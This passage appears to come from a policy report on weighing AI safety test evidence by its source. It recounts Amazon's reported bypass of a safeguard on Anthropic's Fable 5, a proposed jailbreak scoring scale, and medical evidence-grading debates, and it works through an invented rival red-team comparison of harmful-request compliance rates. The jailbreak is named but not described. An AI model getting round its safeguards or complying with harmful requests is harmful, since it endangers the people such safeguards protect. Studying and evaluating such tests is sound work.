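The Fable 5 dispute shows that a government will sometimes act on a competitor's evidence. Amazon, which ran the test, is a kind of rival to Anthropic because it builds its own AI models. But it had also invested billions in Anthropic, supplied it with chips and sold access to its models. Pulling Fable 5 from the market would hurt those interests, so Amazon's warning was less self-serving than the same warning from a company with no stake in Anthropic's success.

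The warning reached the government informally. Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon first told Anthropic about the bypass. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on a call with White House officials that had been arranged for another purpose. The officials encouraged Jassy to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's, were a concern.

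Amazon's finding clearly started the process, but it may not have been the government's only reason to act. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, while Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official later blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding.

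Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked, so Amazon's motives mattered less than they might seem to. Amazon had shown that someone could get past a safeguard, and Anthropic showed that doing so gained little. These findings could both be true and still support different conclusions. The main weakness in the case for withdrawal was that it lacked a comparison with other models, and a regulator that had only discounted Amazon's report for commercial bias would have missed this.

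Under an FDA-style process, the government would have checked the evidence before making its decision. Amazon could have submitted its prompts and full records, Anthropic could have replied, and CAISI could have repeated the test on Fable 5 and several weaker models. If the danger was urgent, the government could have restricted access during the review. A joint review took place over the following two weeks, but only after the government's order had led Anthropic to cut off all its users.

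Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Testers would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure, based on Anthropic's evidence. The criteria are sensible, but the companies drafting the scale would benefit from thresholds that rarely require them to withdraw a product. A government could use their criteria but set the thresholds and do the scoring itself.

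Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its models, help from its staff and a substantial amount of computing power. This support would let the testers run tests they might not otherwise be able to afford, but it would make them depend on the company they were checking. Public funding for at least the repeat tests would reduce that dependence.

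## Whether the source should count when evidence is graded

No AI law passed so far specifies how much officials should discount a developer's results about its own models. People who grade medical evidence have argued for more than a decade about whether company funding should lower a trial's rating, and some of their rules would suit AI tests.

### The case for judging only the method

Jeffrey Drazen, then editor-in-chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, was unhappy that the internists in Kesselheim and colleagues' experiment trusted company-funded trials less, however rigorous the trials were. In a 2012 editorial titled "Believe the Data", he argued that doctors should judge a trial by its design, its data and analysis, and the fairness of its reporting. Brody (2012), in *NEJM: Overly Defensive, or Just Naive?*, also quotes the editorial's moral argument that patients took risks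 to produce the data and "we owe them the courtesy of believing" it. But patients in unpublished trials took the same risks, and a doctor who simply believes what companies publish ignores those patients.

The medical statistician Jonathan Sterne made a narrower argument the following year. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has its reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias on a standard checklist. Some members wanted to add funding to the checklist, so that a company's trial would count as high risk. Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, replied that companies' trials tend to have skilled staff and well-documented procedures, and that there was little evidence of worse methods or more fraud. He argued that the main problems were unreported outcomes, unpublished trials and the choice of comparison drug.

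Marking down a sound trial does nothing about those problems. Sterne saw little sense in rating the published trials of the flu drug Tamiflu as biased. The bias was in any analysis that combined them, because it almost certainly left out trials with negative results.

Sterne's other example was the painkiller Vioxx. In a trial that its maker, Merck, funded and published in 2000, heart attacks were five times as common among patients on Vioxx as among those on an older painkiller, naproxen. The paper suggested that naproxen protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. Sterne pointed out that the warning was in the published results, and a reader who ignored the trial because Merck had paid for it would have missed that warning.

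But the Vioxx case also supports the opposing argument. The trial had no placebo group, so its results alone could not show whether Vioxx was harming patients or naproxen was protecting them. Sterne thought Merck's interests had probably influenced the choice of comparison drug. A reader who kept those interests in mind would have been slower to accept that naproxen was protecting patients.

Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt (2024), in *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies*, add that companies can afford close oversight of every trial site and expect regulators to check their work. They advise readers to rely on the methods and results, skip the authors' interpretation, and watch for weak comparison drugs. This is good advice for judging what appears in the published report.

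### The case for counting the source

Lisa Bero, who led the study of statin trials, argued in a 2013 editorial that Cochrane's checklist should include funding. Company-funded studies tend to favour the company's product, and the existing items did not account for this. Bero thought opponents of the change were assuming that reviewers could identify every cause of bias, measure it perfectly and adjust for it. Bero also noted that funding can bias the evidence even when companies paid for every study and reviewers have no independent results for comparison.

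The 2017 Cochrane review that Bero co-wrote supports this. It found that sponsored studies were 34% more likely to reach conclusions favouring the sponsor's product, and that standard risk-of-bias assessments could not explain the difference. That year Bero was still calling for assessment tools that take funding into account, according to the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017).

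Critics of Drazen's editorial focused on problems that readers can't see. Drazen had listed fair reporting among the things that make a trial valid, but Brody replied that readers can't judge whether reporting is fair. Finding out what is misleading in a seven-page article might mean reading 8,500 pages of data. The NEJM blog post that applauded the sceptical internists similarly argued that a company can choose a weaker comparison drug or swap one outcome for another in a trial that is still large, randomised and blinded.

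### How Cochrane and GRADE treat funding now

Cochrane does not include funding in its risk-of-bias checklist. It let reviewers count sponsorship under "other bias" in its 2008 handbook but told them not to in the 2011 edition. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* explains that the current version of the checklist, RoB 2, has five set areas and no "other" category. In its standards, however, Cochrane calls it "highly desirable" for reviewers to consider how conflicts of interest may have affected a trial's design, its results and the combined analysis.

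Reviewers have handled this inconsistently. Hróbjartsson's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* reports that 32 of 100 reviews built funding into the checklist anyway, while in another sample only 46 of 151 reviews stated who had funded the trials. It also contrasts two reviews. One rated every company-funded trial as high risk, found all 131 of its trials to be high risk and called the evidence very low in quality. The other, on antidepressants, checked whether funding was linked to results, found no substantial difference and rated most comparisons involving several of the drugs as moderate. However, this second review had few independent trials to compare, and many trials had not disclosed their funding.

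TACIT is meant to make such judgements consistent. Reviewers using it look separately at a trial's design, its conduct, and its analysis and reporting. They record "notable concern" if a company or researcher with an important conflict of interest had an important role at any of these stages. Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, in *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, suggest that reviewers then compare the trials that raise concern with the others, or repeat the analysis without them. Sterne and Bero were both in the group that worked on the tool. On its *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* page, Cochrane invites reviewers to use an unpublished version. The developers planned to submit a paper on the tool in early 2026.

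GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of a whole body of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, gives funding a smaller role. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 possible sources of bias in a randomised trial, and funding isn't one of them. Reviewers take funding into account only when they judge whether trials are missing. They should consider lowering the rating if the available studies are all small and companies ran most or all of them, as with 11 company-sponsored trials of flavonoids for haemorrhoids that reported large benefits and had at most 234 patients each. Guyatt also co-wrote the 2024 commentary against marking studies down for industry funding, so the two papers are not independent opinions.

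GRADE also has a rule about the direction of bias, which is useful for findings against interest. In some trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors knew which patients were getting it and would have been inclined to blame it for any symptoms. The trials still found no clear increase in side effects, and the reviewers did not lower the rating because the likely bias ran against the drug. The rule depends on the effect of a specific flaw, not on anyone's motive. This matters for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic each used some tests in 2025 that probably made the other's models look better than they were.

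### Where the positions part

Sterne and Bero agree about most of the facts. Sterne wanted every review to show who had funded the studies, and reviewers to search harder for missing results when most of the evidence came from one company. They disagree about how much of the bias a reader can detect without relying on the company's name.

Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant trials by Turner's group that shows how much a reader can miss. The FDA judged 38 of 74 registered trials to be positive, and companies published 37 of those. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published as positive. A doctor reading the journals would have found 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, presented as positive, though the FDA had judged only 51% of registered trials positive. A careful reader might have spotted some of the 11 recast trials, but could not have learned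 of the 22 missing ones from the published articles.

If readers could see every choice behind a result, knowing the source would add almost nothing. Registers and regulators' files have brought drug trials much closer to that point, so Sterne's position is reasonable for them. AI testing has no such record, which makes Bero's argument stronger there. Sterne's preferred solution, dealing with funding when combining studies, also requires several studies. A new AI model may have only one relevant test, so readers have to judge that test and guess what is missing at the same time.

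### A rival's 30% finding, step by step

Suppose a developer puts the same 400 harmful requests once each to its own model and a rival's, and reports that the rival's complies with 30% and its own with 5%. The margin of error on the 25-point gap is about 5 points, so chance doesn't explain it. A reader who checks only the visible method would probably accept the finding, and one who distrusts all rivals would reject it. Under TACIT, the developer's part in every stage would raise notable concern, but that doesn't tell a reader how many points to take off.

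The developer chose the test, and half of the requests came from old failures of its own model that it had since fixed. On that half, its model complied 1% of the time and the rival's 36%. On the other 200 requests, the figures were 9% and 24%, so the gap shrinks from 25 points overall to 15. If an outside body had written the requests, the reader could have accepted the full 25-point gap at this step.

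Readers can make this correction only if the developer has published the requests and their sources. Publishing the settings helps too, because in this case they show that the developer tested its own model with the safety filter that customers get, but the rival's without one. If the developer had kept all this secret, the finding might still be right, but readers would have to take the developer's word for what the 30% measures. If some requests are too dangerous to publish, the developer can give them to an outside evaluator in confidence.

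The developer's own judge model did the grading, and such judges can favour answers in a familiar style. Experts who don't know which model wrote which answer therefore regrade the answers to the 200 remaining requests. They decide that 12 of the 48 answers counted against the rival were polite refusals, and that the judge missed 4 harmful answers from the developer's model. The rival's rate falls to 18% and the developer's rises to 11%. If the experts had agreed with the judge, readers could have trusted the original 15-point gap more.

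The reader also needs to know what the developer left unpublished. Suppose it ran six tests of this size and published the one with the largest gap. Luck could not have produced the original 25-point gap, but the corrected gap is only 7 points. If the two models were equally safe, the largest of six gaps in the developer's favour would average about 4 points by chance. The developer may also have left out subjects on which the rival's model did better, such as hacking, in which case the finding would apply only to the kinds of request in the published test. A pre-registered plan for a single test would remove the worry about luck, but the developer could still have picked a subject that suited its model.

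The rival's reply is worth reading closely because nobody has more reason to find a mistake or is better placed to find one. If the rival admits that its model has the weakness, that nearly settles the question, as when OpenAI said its own system cards had already reported the weakness in GPT-4.1. A general complaint about bias should change little. Here the rival objects that its filter was off, which is specific and easy to check, and it doesn't dispute that the remaining answers were harmful. Silence is harder to interpret because lawyers may have advised it.

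Finally, an outside evaluator reruns the comparison using human graders and 1,000 new requests of the same kinds, with both filters on. The rival's model complies with 16% of the requests and the developer's with 10%.

| Evidence | Rival's model | Developer's own model | Gap (approximate margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published finding, 400 requests | 30% | 5% | 25 points (±5) |
| Without the developer's fixed failures, 200 requests | 24% | 9% | 15 points (±7) |
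| Same 200 requests after expert regrading | 18% | 11% | 7 points (±7) |
| Outside rerun, 1,000 new requests | 16% | 10% | 6 points (±3) |

The developer was right that the rival's model was less safe on these requests, but it overstated the gap about fourfold. A reader who believed the report would have ranked the models correctly but badly misjudged the size of the gap, while a reader who dismissed it would have missed a real difference. These numbers are invented, and with others the gap could have stayed the same after every check, or reversed.

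After the rerun, the developer's identity hardly matters. GRADE would treat a real case in much the same way. Reviewers rely on the careful studies when their results clearly differ from those of flawed ones, and use both when the results are similar. Before the rerun, a reader who couldn't get answers to some of these questions would have had to guess, and the developer's interest would have been a reason to expect unflattering answers. Readers should therefore discount evidence for its source only where the questions remain open. A reader who has already removed the 10 points due to the choice of requests shouldn't take off more for the same bias because a rival chose them.

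If the developer had instead reported 5% for the rival's model and 30% for its own, leaving the rival's filter off would have worked against that result. Under GRADE's rule on direction, that choice would then be no reason to mark the finding down. The reader would still have to check the other choices one by one, since requests drawn from the developer's own unfixed failures would make the rival's model look better.

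### What each kind of test can establish alone

The table below ranks the kinds of test by how much a reader can conclude from each one alone. "Favourable" means the tested model did well. The top place assumes an outside evaluator that had enough access and controlled its own report. If the developer could edit the report, a favourable outside test would belong closer to a favourable self-test.

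A developer's admission is at least as good as an outside test for establishing that a fault exists, as the odds calculation showed. It ranks second because it reveals little about how the model compares with others. The 30% finding comes from a developer's test that was unfavourable to a rival. If the developer had published the answers, the unchecked finding could show that the rival's model sometimes complied with harmful requests, but not that it did so six times as often as the developer's own model.

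| Rank | Kind of test | What it can establish alone | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside test, favourable or unfavourable | How often a model misbehaves under stated conditions, and how it compares with others tested the same way | Hazards the evaluator lacked the time or access to test |
| 2 | Unfavourable self-test | That the fault exists | Whether there are worse faults, and whether rivals' models share it |
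| 3 | Favourable rival test | That a competitor with a reason to look found no serious fault of that kind | Faults visible only from inside the company; whether the rival was being lenient |
| 4 | Unfavourable rival test | That the model can misbehave in the way shown, if the prompts and answers are public | How often it does so, and whether it is worse than the rival's own model |
| 5 | Favourable self-test | That the developer has a test its model can pass | Whether the model is safe, and how many other tests it failed |
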